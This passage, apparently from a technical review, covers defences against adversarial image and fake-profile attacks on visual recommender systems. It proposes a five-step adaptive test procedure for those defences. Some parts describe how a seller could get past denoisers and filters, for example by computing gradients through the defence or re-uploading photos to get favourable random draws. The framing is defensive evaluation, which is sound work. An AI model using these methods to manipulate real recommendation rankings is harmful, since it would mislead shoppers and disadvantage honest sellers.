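Yin and colleagues computed their main attacks on VBPR and its extractor, not through the denoiser. Their hit ratio of 0.272 under PGD is therefore an upper bound, and an attacker who accounts for the denoiser and the random resizing could lower it. Testing this defence against such an attacker would take much less compute than testing a diffusion purifier, because the denoiser needs only one pass per photo.

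Merra and colleagues attacked their photos before training AiD, so those attacks couldn't have used AiD's gradients. The table compares the attacker's knowledge in published tests with a stronger attack worth trying:

| Defence | What the attacker could use | Stronger attack to try |
|---|---|---|
| APR | Gradients of the defended embeddings | Fake profiles designed against an APR model |
| Robust extractors | The extractor's exact weights | Photos optimised for recommendation scores instead of a class |
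| AiD | Gradients of the recommender, but not of AiD | Gradients through AiD |
| Denoiser with random resizing | Gradients of VBPR and its extractor | Gradients through the denoiser, averaged over random sizes |
| VAT and PamaCF | No access to the model | Profiles optimised on a substitute with the same defence |
| RETURN | No knowledge of the purifier | False items that often occur with the rest of the history |

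APR and the robust extractors have come closest to passing an adaptive test, but each test covers only one kind of attack. The APR attacker changes embeddings directly, which no outsider can do. The attacker in the extractor experiments can upload the altered photos, but tries to get them misclassified rather than to raise an item's recommendation score.

Fake-profile filters also need an adaptive test because many rely on assumptions about what an attack looks like, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Evading a filter may still reduce the attack's reach, as it did in the experiment by Mao and colleagues.

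### Applying the same standard to adversarial training

Adversarial training also needs testing against kinds of attack not used in training. A robust extractor trained on changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value may do worse against a perturbation that changes a few pixels a lot. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on attacks that cap the largest pixel change gives limited protection under other measures of distance.

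Training against a weak attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is. One of the nine defences combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. It kept 80% accuracy against the attack used in training but only 30% against a better one.

If the extractor is robust, the attacker can also use another channel, such as fake accounts. Any defence meant to protect the whole recommender therefore needs to be tested against a combined attack like *AUV-Fusion*.

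### Using both defences together

Combining two defences doesn't necessarily protect better than using one. Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness. With thermometer encoding added, accuracy under attack was 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone at the same perturbation budget. This is probably because the combined system had trained on a weaker attack.

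For recommenders, Merra and colleagues combined AiD with AMR. AiD reduced the shift in AMR's scores by 16% to 83%, but the shift was smaller with AiD and AMR than with AiD and VBPR in only three of six comparisons. This experiment doesn't show whether adding AMR helps, because the two recommenders' shifts are hard to compare and the attacker didn't account for AiD.

Neither Merra and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues put their denoiser in front of an adversarially trained extractor. That combination seems more promising because the denoiser may leave some alterations behind, and the extractor has been trained on altered pixels. The extractor would probably need further training on denoised photos, including ones altered to get past the denoiser.

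### A test procedure

Each of the following steps repeats the four-condition test and measures how much the attack gains over the same system's clean run. The tester should set the largest acceptable gain in advance, for example one extra promoted item per 100 places.

1. **Try an unseen type of attack.** For a denoiser trained on FGSM and PGD, this could be a Carlini–Wagner attack, a smooth perturbation or an image from a diffusion model. For a fake-profile defence, it could be an attack with very few accounts. The defence fails if the gain exceeds the limit, even if it blocks every familiar attack.

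2. **Increase the budget.** The tester can raise the pixel limit from 4/255 to 8, 16 and 32/255, or add more fake accounts. The defence fails if the gain exceeds the limit at any budget in the threat model. A sudden jump just above the training budget is a warning even if that budget is outside the threat model. The test itself fails if a much larger budget doesn't help the attacker. With no limit on pixel changes, a seller could simply upload the bestseller's photo, so an unlimited attack should gain at least as much as that.

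3. **Give the attacker the defence.** For photos, the tester should compute gradients through the denoiser, extractor and recommender together. Lee and Kim used 200 PGD steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, or 4,000 gradient computations per photo. For a filter, the attacker can run a copy of it and keep only the profiles that it accepts. The defence fails if the gain exceeds the limit. If the informed attack does less harm than the uninformed one, the test is faulty, because an informed attacker could always use the uninformed attack.

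Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, or a random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) caution in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of such signs doesn't prove that the gradients are useful.

4. **Repeat the attack.** If a shop stores a photo's features after one random purification, a seller who uploads the photo again gets another draw. The tester should submit each attacked photo as often as the shop allows, say ten times, and keep the best result for the attacker. The defence fails if that result exceeds the limit, even if the average doesn't. Restricting repeat uploads or averaging the features over several draws may help, but either change requires a new test.

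5. **Test both layers together.** The tester should compare the denoiser alone, the robust extractor alone and the two combined, each against an attack designed for that exact system. The combination fails if it protects no better than its stronger part, because the extra layer then adds cost without a benefit. If the threat model includes fake accounts, this step should also combine them with altered photos.

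Slow tests are a practical problem, especially with diffusion purifiers. *Keep It Real* estimates that its successful attack could process only 16 images a day on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. At that speed, attacking all 110,636 photos in Amazon Men would take about 19 years. A sample is enough for most purposes, and *NADD* (2026) uses 512 images for this reason. However, this slowness doesn't protect the shop, since a seller with five products could attack all their photos in less than a day.
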